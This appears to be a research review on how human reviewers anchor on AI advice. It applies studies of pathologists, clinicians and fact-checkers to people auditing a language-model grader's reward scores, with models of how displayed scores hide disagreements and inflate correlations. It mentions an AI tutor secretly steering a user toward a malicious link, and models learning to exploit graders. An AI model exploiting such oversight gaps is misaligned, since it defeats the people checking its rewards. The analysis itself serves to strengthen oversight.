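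These counts depend heavily on how close an image's true percentage is to the 25% threshold. Suppose the true percentage is 20%, a pathologist first says 22% and the AI's estimate is 35%. The regression predicts a final estimate of 27.5%, which counts as an overturned judgment although she moved by less than 6 points. If the true percentage and her first estimate are both 60% and the AI's estimate is 30%, the regression predicts a final estimate of about 46%. That is a much larger mistake, but it doesn't count because 46% is still above the threshold.

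Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%, similar to the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. This rate is a share of all assisted judgments, including those in which bad advice could not have overturned a correct judgment because the AI was right or the expert's first estimate was already wrong. If the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for four of the 20 images, for example, at most 112 judgments were at risk, and 38 would be about a third of them. The overall rate can therefore be low even if experts often defer to the AI when it is wrong.

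### Changes that would have happened anyway

No group repeated the task without the AI. This is a serious limitation because pathologists' second estimates could move towards the AI's even if they never saw it. People who estimate the same thing twice rarely give the same answer, and a pathologist who happens to overestimate the tumour cell percentage in an image the first time will probably give a lower figure the second time. That figure will tend to be closer to the truth, and so closer to the estimate of any reasonably accurate AI.

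A hypothetical calculation illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose the true percentages have a standard deviation of 25 points across the images, and the errors of the pathologist and the AI each have a standard deviation of 15. Suppose also that the pathologist's errors are independent between her two estimates and that she never sees the AI's estimate. A regression of her second estimate on her first and on the AI's would still give the AI's a weight of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.44 in the experiment.

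That is an extreme case, since pathologists surely repeat some of their errors. If half the variance of her errors came from mistakes she would make again on the same image, the AI's apparent weight would be 0.21, and a measured weight of 0.44 would correspond to a true weight of about 0.29, because 0.29 + 0.71 × 0.21 is 0.44. If she repeated all her errors exactly, the apparent weight would be zero and the true weight would be 0.44.

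An appendix to the article helps to show that the experts responded to the AI. Rosbach and colleagues ran the regression separately for good advice, where the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and bad advice, where it was further away. The AI's weight was 0.74 for good advice and 0.30 for bad advice. The researchers conclude that the experts gave less weight to bad advice but could not disregard it completely.

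The gap between 0.74 and 0.30 is weak evidence that experts could recognise bad advice, because sorting the advice into good and bad creates a gap by itself. Advice is more likely to count as good when the expert's first estimate was far from the truth, which is also when a second look would bring the expert closer to the AI. In the hypothetical case where experts see no AI estimate and make entirely new errors on the second estimate, the same sorting would give weights of 0.74 and 0.16.

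The 0.30 for bad advice is more informative. Its 95% confidence interval, 0.22 to 0.37, lies above 0.16, so some influence remains even under these pessimistic assumptions. The true weight would be about 0.16 if all the errors were fresh and about 0.24 if half their variance came from repeated mistakes. These figures depend on invented standard deviations, but they suggest that inaccurate advice moved the experts roughly a fifth of the way towards it.

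### Weights in other studies

Experiments in which people revise an estimate immediately largely avoid this problem, because their opinions have little time to drift. Rosbach and colleagues compare their result with three such weights from earlier research: about 0.3 for human advice, 0.45 for algorithmic advice and 0.54 for general practitioners using an algorithm.

The figure of 0.3 is a reasonable summary of older experiments but may be a little low. The meta-analysis of advice-taking discussed earlier found an average of 0.37 for advice from sources described in neutral terms.

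The 0.45 comes from a single task. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess from a photograph how heavy someone was, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the truth. People gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. The weights were lower when people predicted the chart positions of songs or how attractive one stranger would find another, but people still gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm.

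The 0.54 comes from *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022). In the study, 157 general practitioners read descriptions of 20 imaginary patients and estimated each one's risk of bowel cancer, then saw a validated risk calculator's estimate. A reminder of their first estimate stayed on the page, and they had to retype it if they wanted to keep it, so that keeping it wouldn't be easier than changing it. Their first estimates were 16.5 percentage points from the calculator's on average, and they moved 10.2 points toward it.

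The doctors weren't necessarily gullible to give the calculator this much weight. Its developers had derived it from the records of 2.5 million patients, and Pálfi and colleagues argue that the best weight would have been close to 1. Half of the doctors read about how the calculator worked and how accurate it was, but this made no significant difference to how far they moved their estimates.

*An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death* (Bruun, White and colleagues, 2022) provides the best comparison between human and machine advice among clinicians. In the trial, 283 palliative care staff estimated the chance that patients with advanced cancer would survive for two weeks. Two groups received identical advice. The group that thought it came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.44, and the group that thought it came from a clinician in a different profession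 gave it a weight of 0.31. The algorithm group had read that the algorithm was about as accurate as a doctor or nurse, so they had no obvious reason to prefer it.

| People | What they estimated | Weight on machine advice | Weight on human advice | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 pathology experts | Tumour cell percentage | 0.44 | Not tested | Regression |
| 157 general practitioners | Cancer risk | 0.54 | Not tested | Average of ratios |
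| 283 palliative care staff | Chance of surviving two weeks | 0.44 | 0.31 | Average of ratios |
| 202 lay people | A person's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 | Average of ratios |
| 215 lay people | Chart positions of songs | 0.37 | 0.21 | Average of ratios |
| 286 lay people | Romantic attraction | 0.38 | 0.26 | Average of ratios |
| 69 players of a forecasting game | Forecasts | 0.55 and 0.65 | 0.55 | Regression |

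The last row comes from Liu and Sinchaisri, who tested two AIs, one personal and one belonging to an organisation. Their confidence intervals are so wide that the three weights could easily be equal. They also calculated the ordinary ratio for the same players, which was 0.41 for the personal AI instead of the 0.55 from regression. Regression gives large disagreements more influence, while an average of ratios counts every case equally. Similarly, in the general practitioners' data, each additional point between a doctor's estimate and the calculator's went with 0.67 points of additional movement, although the average ratio was 0.54.

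The pathologists' 0.44 is therefore not strictly comparable with the 0.45 and 0.54 that Rosbach and colleagues cite. If the doctors' figure were calculated the same way as the pathologists', it would be nearer to two thirds. The studies still all show that clinicians move considerably toward a machine's number, and those by Logg and Bruun suggest that labelling a number as a machine's adds between 0.12 and 0.16 to its weight.

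Few of the general practitioners moved about halfway towards the calculator's estimate. Only 12% of responses had a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, while 29% kept the first estimate and 27% adopted the calculator's exactly. If reviewers of a grader's scores behaved this way, more than a quarter of their ratings would be copies of the grader's.

### Time pressure

In the pathology experiment, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 when the experts worked at their own pace to 0.48 under the countdown, and the weight on their first estimates fell from 0.57 to 0.50. A second measure of reliance also rose, from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase.

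Relying more on the AI under time pressure can be sensible, because hurried judgments are less reliable. The countdown increased the experts' unaided errors from 13.6 to 15.3 points. Less reliable first estimates would also predict later ones less well, so the regression would give the AI more weight even if the experts treated its advice the same way. This could explain part of the rise in that weight, which was small, from 0.41 to 0.48.

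Bad advice overturned 19 correct judgments with the countdown and 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues argue that these mistakes were more severe with the countdown, since their average error rose from 19.4 to 27.8 points. But errors varied widely within each group, and the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

In the experiments on river lengths and house cats, time limits made no clear difference to anchoring. The contrast may arise because a pathologist can use extra time to look at more cells, while someone guessing the length of a river has nothing more to inspect. A reviewer of a long answer is more like the pathologist. However, a limit of ten seconds per image is an artificial kind of pressure. Rosbach and colleagues note that pressure in a clinic usually comes from the number of cases waiting, and the same is probably true for people who rate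 outputs in bulk.

### Experience as partial protection

More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues grouped them into four bands of experience (under 5 years, 5 to 10, 10 to 15, and over 15). Reliance fell by 0.06 with each band (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.09). For experts with average confidence, the fitted model predicts a reliance of about 0.65 in the lowest band and 0.47 in the highest. By this prediction, even experts with more than 15 years' experience moved almost halfway from their first estimate to the AI's.

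The evidence for this decline is thin. Only two experts had less than 5 years' experience and three had 10 to 15, so the result depends mostly on comparing eight people with fifteen. The measure of reliance is also questionable:

reliance = distance from first to final estimate ÷ (distance from first to final estimate + distance from final estimate to AI's)

This formula does not account for the direction of a change. If a pathologist first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and then says 10%, she has moved away from the AI's estimate, but her reliance is still 10 ÷ (10 + 30), or 0.25. The formula therefore counts inconsistency as reliance, and experienced pathologists may have scored lower partly because they gave more similar answers on the two occasions.

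The palliative care trial doesn't have this weakness to the same degree, because its participants revised their estimates straight away. Total years in healthcare made almost no difference, with an average weight of 0.36 for staff with up to 14 years and 0.38 for those with more. Experience in palliative care mattered slightly, with a weight of 0.43 for people with up to 5 years and about 0.35 for everyone else. Familiarity with the task may protect somewhat against anchoring, but in this trial the benefit stopped growing after the first few years.

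In the pathology experiment, experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less. Pálfi and colleagues found the same among general practitioners. However, the pathologists who were more confident in their assisted estimates relied on the AI more. They rated their confidence as they submitted each estimate, so agreeing with the AI may have made them more confident.

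Giving a machine's advice less weight is not always an advantage. Logg and colleagues also tested 70 US national security professionals, who gave little weight to advice from either people or algorithms. On three forecasts about business and world events, they were less accurate than lay people who had received the same algorithmic advice. Three forecasts are too few to establish how much accuracy people usually lose by discounting advice. A reward check needs an independent opinion, so discounting the grader's score would have some value there even when the grader was right.

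## Fact-checkers shown an AI's verdict, confidence or evidence

The pathologists saw the AI's estimate together with the cells it had marked, so their experiment can't show which part of the display influenced them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, asked online workers whether sentences written by the company's language model, Gemini, were accurate. They separated the parts of the display by showing different groups different pieces of an AI checker's work. This task is closer to a reward check than estimating ages or tumour cells, because people were checking a language model's output after another model had already checked it.

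### The 280 sentences that left the AI unsure

The 1,918 sentences came from real conversations with Gemini in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each one, and the researchers treated the majority's verdict as correct. They trained an AI checker, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, explain whether the quotations supported each claim, and give an overall verdict of accurate or inaccurate.

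They ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and used its most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave this verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 valid runs called a sentence accurate, the verdict was "accurate" and the confidence was 61%. Because there were only two possible verdicts, the confidence could not fall below 50%.

Across all the sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and unaided raters 75.1%, so raters who copied every AI verdict would have become more accurate. To find a use for human judgment, Jain and colleagues looked for sentences on which people did better than the AI, and found them where the AI's confidence was low. On the 280 sentences with a confidence of 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote of several unaided raters 71.3%.

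Giving these 280 sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI produced an overall accuracy of 89.3%. This is called complementarity, when people and an AI do better together than either does alone. The human advantage may be a little smaller on new sentences, because the researchers picked the 62% cut-off after seeing which cut-offs worked best on these.

The cut-off also limited the kind of mistake the comparison could cover. The AI was wrong on about 110 of the 280 sentences, enough to show how its errors affect people, but it made none of those errors with high confidence. A model in training can learn to produce answers that its grader confidently overrates, and this comparison provides no evidence about how people respond to that kind of error.

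### Accuracy under each display

For the main comparison, the researchers divided workers into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked unaided. The others saw some or all of the AI's search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence. One of these groups saw a complete case for each of two opposite verdicts.

The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences for the unaided group and seven of the other groups. The approximate figures are the researchers' regression estimates converted into percentages.

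| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict | About 78% or more | About 53% to 57% (not significantly lower) |
| Verdict and confidence | About 78% or more | About 53% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 43% |
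| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | About 46% |
| Two opposing cases | No significant change | No significant change |

The 71.3% in the table covers only the sentences the AI got right, and it matches the earlier majority-vote figure by coincidence. Across all 280 sentences, the average unaided rater in this wave was right 67.3% of the time.

Showing the evidence, reasoning and verdict together raised accuracy the most when the AI was right and lowered it the most when the AI was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was 69.8%, not significantly higher than the 67.3% achieved without help. Someone who only wanted accurate labels might therefore see no problem with this display.

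The display is much worse for measuring the AI's accuracy. Suppose an engineer estimates accuracy from how often raters agree with the AI. Unaided raters agreed with about 71% of its correct verdicts and 38% of its wrong ones, or 58% overall. This is close to the AI's true accuracy of 60.5%, partly because the correct verdicts they rejected roughly offset the wrong ones they accepted. With the evidence, reasoning and verdict on the screen, agreement would be about 75%, roughly 15 points above the true accuracy.

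The experiment doesn't establish that showing raters only the AI's verdict is safe, or that adding its confidence made the verdict harmful. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw only the verdict did not do significantly worse than unaided raters, while those who also saw its confidence did. But theesult with confidence was barely significant (p = 0.042), and the harm from the verdict alone could be almost as large.

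Evidence was the only display that significantly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3%. It helped when the AI was right and did no apparent harm when it was wrong. This is plausible because quotations can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. But the overall gain could be due to chance. Its p-value was 0.023, and if none of the nine displays worked, there would still be nearly a one-in-five chance of at least one result that strong (treating the comparisons as independent). The effect when the AI was wrong is also uncertain. If that estimate is about as precise as those for the other displays, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 10.

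Evidence could also have helped in ways unrelated to its content. Raters who saw it spent much longer on each sentence than unaided raters, so some of the gain in accuracy may reflect extra effort. The researchers also counted it as a mistake when raters answered that they couldn't confidently assess a sentence, so evidence may have raised accuracy partly by making raters more willing to commit to an answer.

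Offering money for accuracy did not stop the AI's errors from misleading raters. Jain and colleagues promised some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. On sentences the AI had got wrong, unaided raters did better with this incentive than without it (67.1% compared with 61.4%), but those who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict still did much worse there than unaided raters. Incentives had also made little difference to anchoring on numbers.

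### Passages compared with explanations

Another experiment supports the distinction between giving reviewers material and giving them a conclusion. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three science articles, about 30% of which were wrong. One group saw the full article, another saw three relevant passages, and the third saw a second AI's explanation of whether the extracted fact was right.

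People who saw the explanation accepted 86.5% of the answers, those with the article 71.5% and those with the passages 64.7%. These rates and the groups' overall accuracy imply that people caught about 40% of the wrong answers with the explanation, 74% with the article and 81% with the passages. They took 25 seconds per answer with the explanation, 46 with the article and 33 with the passages.

The test put explanations at some disadvantage, because the researchers told the second AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes argued against them anyway. But a language-model grader that explains its own score also justifies a conclusion. The type of help made no clear difference to accuracy on short answers, such as where a study took place. On lists and summaries, people given the explanation were less accurate than those given the article. Many answers in a reward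 check are long, so they may be more like the summaries.

### What a displayed confidence adds

On the 280 Gemini sentences, raters who saw the AI's confidence did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong, even though the confidence was low (never above 62%) and the instructions explained that it was roughly the chance that the AI's verdict was right. Among raters who also saw the evidence and reasoning, adding the confidence made little difference (46% accuracy with it, 43% without).

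People respond to an AI's confidence, sometimes when they shouldn't. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people saw an AI's verdict on eight claims, its certainty, and two documents they could open. For each claim, they chose to use the verdict or do more research. They used the verdict 62.6% of the time when the certainty was high and 46.5% when it was low, although the researchers had balanced the claims so that certainty was unrelated to whether the verdict was right.

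People with access to the documents used 73.4% of the AI's correct verdicts and 35.7% of its wrong ones, so access either helped them tell the two apart or at least didn't prevent it. Nobody judged the claims without the AI, so it's unclear whether the 35.7% reflects over-reliance.

A confidence percentage is ambiguous. In eight interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), some people took it as the chance that an answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its work, so she wouldn't need to. In the paper's experiment with 5,151 people, indicators of confidence or sources had only small effects on how accurate an answer seemed.

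People can learn how an AI's stated confidence relates to its accuracy. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes an experiment in which people used an AI's stated confidence to predict whether its answer was right. Their predictions improved over repeated trials, even when the AI was overconfident or when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. This learning depends on finding out which answers were right. Reviewers of open-ended answers seldom find out, so they may never discover that a grader is overconfident.

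### Practised raters

Jain and colleagues ran a third wave with the same pool of workers, who by then had more experience of fact-checking. On the 280 uncertain sentences, individual unaided raters were right 74.1% of the time, up from 67.3%. Showing raters the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Those who saw the evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than unaided raters.

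The second-wave figures imply that raters who saw the AI's full output were right about 69% of the time, barely changed from the first wave. Unaided raters improved by nearly 7 points between the waves. The display therefore probably did not become more misleading, but it seems to have kept skilled raters only about as accurate as unskilled ones.

Practice may not fully explain the change. The researchers didn't assign people to be experienced or inexperienced, and weaker raters may have been more likely to leave the pool. People could also take part in several of the third-wave experiments, so someone in the unaided group might have learned from evidence the AI had shown them earlier.

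The same uncertainty affects the study's best result. Combining the AI's verdicts with the majority vote of raters who saw evidence gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the raters were unaided. But the 91.3% came from a separate group open to everyone who had taken part before, while the 89.3% came from the first wave. In the third wave, when both groups had practised raters, the figures were 90.5% and 90.3%. Much of the two-point gain may therefore have come from the raters' experience.

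In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), people who discussed possible misinformation with an AI over four weeks gradually went from questioning the AI to passively agreeing with it, and they became worse at detecting fake content on their own. An organisation that always shows reviewers the grader's output might therefore weaken the skills they need to check the grader.

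### The same approach on harder questions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) went beyond fact-checking single sentences and tried a similar approach on 1,886 questions about specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long texts and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. Rishub Jain directed this project too, so it isn't an independent check of the earlier work. The AI was GPT-5-mini, and the raters were online workers without specialist expertise.

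The main test of assistance used 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. The AI's most common answer was right on 46 of them and wrong on the other 76. Some raters saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Others saw the question split into smaller tasks. They answered the ones the AI was unsure about, and the AI then assembled a final answer.

| Help from the AI | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
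|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two suggested answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Smaller tasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

The two suggestions raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right (p = 0.006) and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the second gain was not significant (p = 0.213). Xu and colleagues interpret this difference as over-reliance, but it isn't, because the raters did slightly better with help even when the AI was wrong. Anyone who gives an AI's answer some weight will benefit more when it is right. The difference is also only about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

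The risk is clearer on the 76 questions where the AI's most common answer was wrong. Raters adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time, and 22% of those answers were correct, evidently because one of the suggestions was sometimes right. In 48% of all cases (0.61 × 0.78), then, a rater gave a wrong answer that the AI had suggested, though some would have given the same answer alone. Raters who rejected both suggestions were right 28.9% of the time, but they may simply have known more about the question.

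Xu and colleagues also report that people anchored on the first suggestion and neglected the second. They base this on a review of questions that raters got wrong despite seeing the correct answer, and the observation concerns two sets that contributed only seven questions. The AI was giving its two most likely answers, so preferring the first might also have been reasonable.

Splitting questions into smaller tasks had a different problem. In one conversation about gardening, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link. The split produced ten tasks about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Every final answer about deception was wrong. A score broken down by criterion could mislead a reviewer in the same way if the answer's main fault falls outside the criteria.

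Complementarity almost disappeared on this wider set of questions. Over the 952 test questions used to measure it, the best division of questions between people and the AI got 69.3% right, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone, a difference of about four questions. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which ones. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Reviewers who are sent only the outputs a grader is unsure about could therefore miss its most serious mistakes.

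### From verdicts to scores

A rater can only agree or disagree with a verdict, but she can move part of the way toward a score. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that, of the usual measures of reliance, only the weight of advice can be extended to numerical estimates. The result of a fact-checking experiment doesn't convert directly into an expected shift on a ten-point scale.

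The closest equivalent to the pathologists' weights is the share of disagreements that the display removed. Unaided raters disagreed with 28.7% of the AI's correct verdicts, and showing the evidence, reasoning and verdict cut this to 14%, a reduction of about half. When the AI was wrong, the display cut disagreement from 61.5% to about 43%, a reduction of 30%. These shares resemble the weights of 0.74 for good advice and 0.30 for bad advice, but a weight can also reflect partial movement toward the advice, whereas a 30% reduction means that, on balance, three in ten raters who would have resisted a wrong verdict accepted it completely.

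Yes-or-no answers also hide small shifts in a rater's confidence. Suppose a rater is 80% sure that a sentence is accurate, and an AI's verdict of "inaccurate" reduces this to 60%. She still answers "accurate", so the data show no effect, whereas a fall from 60% to 40% would have reversed her answer. Both shifts could lower her rating on a ten-point scale. In the pathology experiment, for example, bad advice pushed only 7% of judgments across the 25% threshold, although the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44. Finding no significant harm from a bare verdict is therefore weak evidence that a bare score would leave ratings unchanged.

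The difference between showing a conclusion and showing the material behind it should carry over better to automated grading. A grader's score is a conclusion, like a verdict. Many graders also write a justification, and a reviewer who sees both is in much the same position as the raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, the combination that did the most harm when the AI was wrong. A justification can also help the reviewer notice a bad score. Some participants in the certainty experiment noticed errors in the AI's logic, but on the Gemini sentences this benefit was too small to prevent over-reliance.

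Showing reviewers evidence instead of a score is likely to help most where the grading criteria are factual. Reviewers can use a quotation from a medical guideline to check whether an answer gives the right dosage, but they still have to judge for themselves whether its explanation deserves a 7 or an 8.

Over-reliance is also harder to measure with scores than with verdicts. In the fact-checking experiments, every verdict was either right or wrong, but a grader that gives 8 to an answer worth 7 is only slightly wrong.

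## How far a grader's score would bias human checks of rewards

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that showed a language-model grader's score to some people checking rewards and hid it from others, so any figure for the bias in a reward check is an estimate. A simple model can calculate one using weights from other experiments, and a few studies of people checking a language model's judgments help show which weights are realistic.

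### The closest experiments

One of the closest experiments comes from machine translation. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had professional translators score translations from 0 to 100. Some worked unaided, while others saw passages that GPT-4 had marked as errors and could edit those marks before choosing a score. The average score was 81.8 without the marks and 76.7 with them. GPT-4 gave no score of its own, so the experiment doesn't measure how much weight reviewers give a displayed score. Some of the 5-point fall may be justified, because the marks could have drawn attention to real errors.

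The researchers also damaged some translations in ways that GPT-4's marks didn't show, such as by inserting squirrels into a sentence about a meeting. Translators who saw the marks noticed the damage more often than those who didn't (71% compared with 56%), and both groups gave the damaged text the same average score, 52.6. Zouhar and colleagues conclude that automation bias was low. That seems right for this kind of damage, but a wrong dosage in a fluent medical answer is much harder to spot.

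In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) tested whether professional translators would remove false error marks. They gave the translators a set of marks without saying whether a person or a program had made them. On one document per language pair, they added marks at random places where none of three earlier human raters had found an error. Translators left 12.8% of these added marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German. The medians were lower, at 8.8% and 13.5%, because a few translators kept many of the marks, including one who kept 78.8%. A language model's mistakes are usually more plausible than randomly placed marks, so people might accept more of them.

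There is also some evidence on the preference labels that developers use to train reward models, which record which of two answers a person thinks is better. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), people, mostly graduate students, chose between two answers and then saw GPT-4's judgment if it disagreed with theirs. They called that judgment reasonable in 75% of cases and wanted to change their choice in 34%. Since changing a choice means fully adopting GPT-4's view, this corresponds to an average weight of roughly 0.34 on its judgment. But no comparison group reconsidered its choices without seeing GPT-4's judgment, and some people might have changed their minds anyway.

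Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between AI answers and then justify their choices. In 200 cases, the justification page secretly showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People did not report the switch in 91% of these cases. The page showed only one answer, so this was partly a test of memory, but it suggests that many preference labels would be easy to sway.

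These studies give figures between about 0.1 and 0.35, mostly for all-or-nothing decisions. Weights for numerical estimates tend to be higher; the pathologists' weight was 0.44. The calculations below use 0.44 as the main case and 0.2 and 0.5 as alternatives.

### A model of one anchored rating

The model applies the weight of advice, *w*, to the rating a reviewer would have given blind:

shown rating = (1 − *w*) × blind rating + *w* × grader's score

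Subtracting both sides from the grader's score gives the disagreement that the check records:

grader's score − shown rating = (1 − *w*) × (grader's score − blind rating)

Anchoring therefore multiplies every disagreement by 1 − *w*. If *w* is 0.44 and blind reviewers would rate answers 1 point below the grader's scores on average, anchored reviewers will rate them 0.56 points below.

Suppose the grader gives an answer 9 and the engineer would have given it 4 without seeing that score. With the 9 on her screen, she gives it 0.56 × 4 + 0.44 × 9, or 6.2, which shrinks the gap from 5 points to 2.8. If her organisation investigates gaps of 3 points or more, it will miss this answer. It would catch the answer only if the score she would have given on her own differed from the grader's by at least 3 ÷ 0.56, or about 5.4 points.

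If reviewers had to enter whole numbers, a reviewer would round 6.2 down to 6, and the rule would only just catch the answer. It would still miss blind gaps of 3 and 4 points, because they shrink to about 1.7 and 2.2, which both round to 2.

The model also applies to checks in which reviewers only agree or disagree. *RobustMAD* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that inspect industrial products, used GPT-5 as its judge. Five experts saw GPT-5's score and explanation and agreed with 93.8% of its judgments. The researchers recognised the risk of anchoring but considered blind scoring too laborious. If the experts accepted 44% of the judgments they would otherwise have rejected, disagreement without anchoring would have been about 11% instead of 6.2%, and agreement would have been 89%. If they accepted 20%, agreement would have been 92%, so anchoring might not have changed the conclusion much.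 The agree-or-disagree format could matter more, because an expert who would have given a 7 may agree with an 8.

### Inflated correlations

Developers often summarise a check by the correlation between the reviewers' ratings and the grader's scores. Anchoring raises this correlation because the grader's score influences the rating it is compared with.

Let ρ be the correlation between the blind ratings and the grader's scores, and suppose both have the same variance, σ². The covariance between the shown ratings and the grader's scores is then σ² × (*w* + (1 − *w*)ρ). The variance of the shown ratings is σ² × (*w*² + (1 − *w*)² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρ). Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation that the check would report:

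apparent correlation = (*w* + (1 − *w*)ρ) ÷ √(*w*² + (1 − *w*)² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρ)

If the true correlation is 0.50 and *w* is 0.44, the top of this fraction is 0.72 and the bottom is √0.7536, or about 0.87. The apparent correlation is then 0.83, which makes a mediocre grader look good. Even if the blind ratings had no relationship to the grader's scores, the apparent correlation would be 0.62.

A true correlation of 0.50 is not unusually low. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people rated a sample of work without seeing a language-model judge's scores. The judge's scores correlated with their average rating at 0.575 for image generation, 0.171 for outreach messages and 0.156 for inventing acronyms. With a weight of 0.44, the formula raises these correlations to roughly 0.86, 0.70 and 0.69. Anchored reviewers could therefore have made the judge appear to agree fairly well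 with people on the last two tasks, where agreement was weak.

Anchoring also distorts comparisons between graders. For *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), researchers collected human evaluations of responses to 1,000 prompts and used them to compare graders and choose one for training. The graders' average AUC was 0.811 on general prompts and 0.768 on expert ones. AUC here is the chance that a grader ranks a criterion people marked as met above one they marked as unmet.

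Suppose an organisation compares two equally good graders by how well their scores correlate with reviewers' scores, but the reviewers see only one grader's scores. If the true correlations among the reviewers and both graders are all 0.50, the displayed grader would have an apparent correlation with the reviewers of 0.83, and the other only 0.58. The organisation would probably keep the grader whose scores it already displayed.

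### Moving partway or copying the score

An average weight of 0.44 could also mean that 44% of reviewers copy the grader's score and the rest ignore it. The average rating of the answer in the example is 6.2 either way, but if every reviewer moves partway toward the score, each records a gap of 2.8, which is too small to trigger an investigation. If 44% copy the score instead, the other 56% still rate the answer 4, and the gap triggers an investigation whenever one of them does the check.

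The table extends the example to a whole audit. It assumes that blind ratings and the grader's scores have the same average, that each has a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the correlation between them is 0.50. The gaps between them therefore also have a standard deviation of 2 points. The last two columns show how many of 1,000 answers would have a recorded gap of at least 3 points in either direction if the gaps follow a bell curve.

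| Average weight | Rating of the example answer | Smallest blind gap caught if everyone moves partway | Apparent correlation if everyone moves partway | Answers caught if everyone moves partway | Answers caught if some reviewers copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (blind) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.50 | 134 | 134 |
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 0.65 | 61 | 107 |
| 0.44 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 0.83 | 7 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 0.87 | 3 | 67 |

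With a weight of 0.2, the rule still catches the example answer, but it catches fewer than half of the answers that a blind check would. At 0.44 and above, it catches almost nothing if every reviewer moves partway toward the grader's score. Big gaps are rare, so raising the smallest detectable gap from 3 points to 5.4 excludes nearly all the gaps that a blind check would catch.

Copying does less damage than partial movement in the table, but it can do more in other cases. If the blind gap is 6 points and *w* is 0.44, reviewers who move partway all record a gap of about 3.4, which the rule always catches. If reviewers copy instead, the rule still catches only 56% of cases.

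If every reviewer moved exactly 44% of the way toward the grader's score, the organisation could lower its threshold from 3 points to 1.7 and catch the same answers as a blind check. It would need some blind ratings to estimate *w*, and a scale fine enough that rounding doesn't erase small gaps. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help with reviewers who copy the score, because their ratings no longer show any disagreement.

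Real reviewers probably do both. General practitioners who used a cancer-risk calculator often kept their own estimate or adopted the calculator's exactly, and relatively few settled near the middle. Most of Riley and colleagues' translators removed nearly all the false marks, but a few kept many. This evidence favours the last column of the table over the one before it. However, rating on a ten-point scale leaves more room for compromise than deciding whether to delete a mark, so the true figure for a reward check could lie between those two columns.

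### Why more reviewers don't remove the bias

Averaging several ratings reduces random differences between reviewers. It doesn't reduce a pull that affects them all in the same direction. If *n* reviewers see the same score, their average is:

average shown rating = (1 − *w*) × average blind rating + *w* × grader's score

Adding reviewers makes the average blind rating more precise, but it doesn't reduce the influence of the grader's score. Suppose blind ratings of the example answer would average 4, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Anchored ratings would average 6.2, with a standard deviation of 0.84. With 25 reviewers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5.9 to 6.5. A larger panel would narrow the interval, but it would still center near 6.2 instead of 4.

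The reviewers would also appear more reliable. If two reviewers' blind ratings correlate at 0.50 with each other and with the grader's scores, a weight of 0.44 on the grader's score raises the correlation between their ratings to 0.79.

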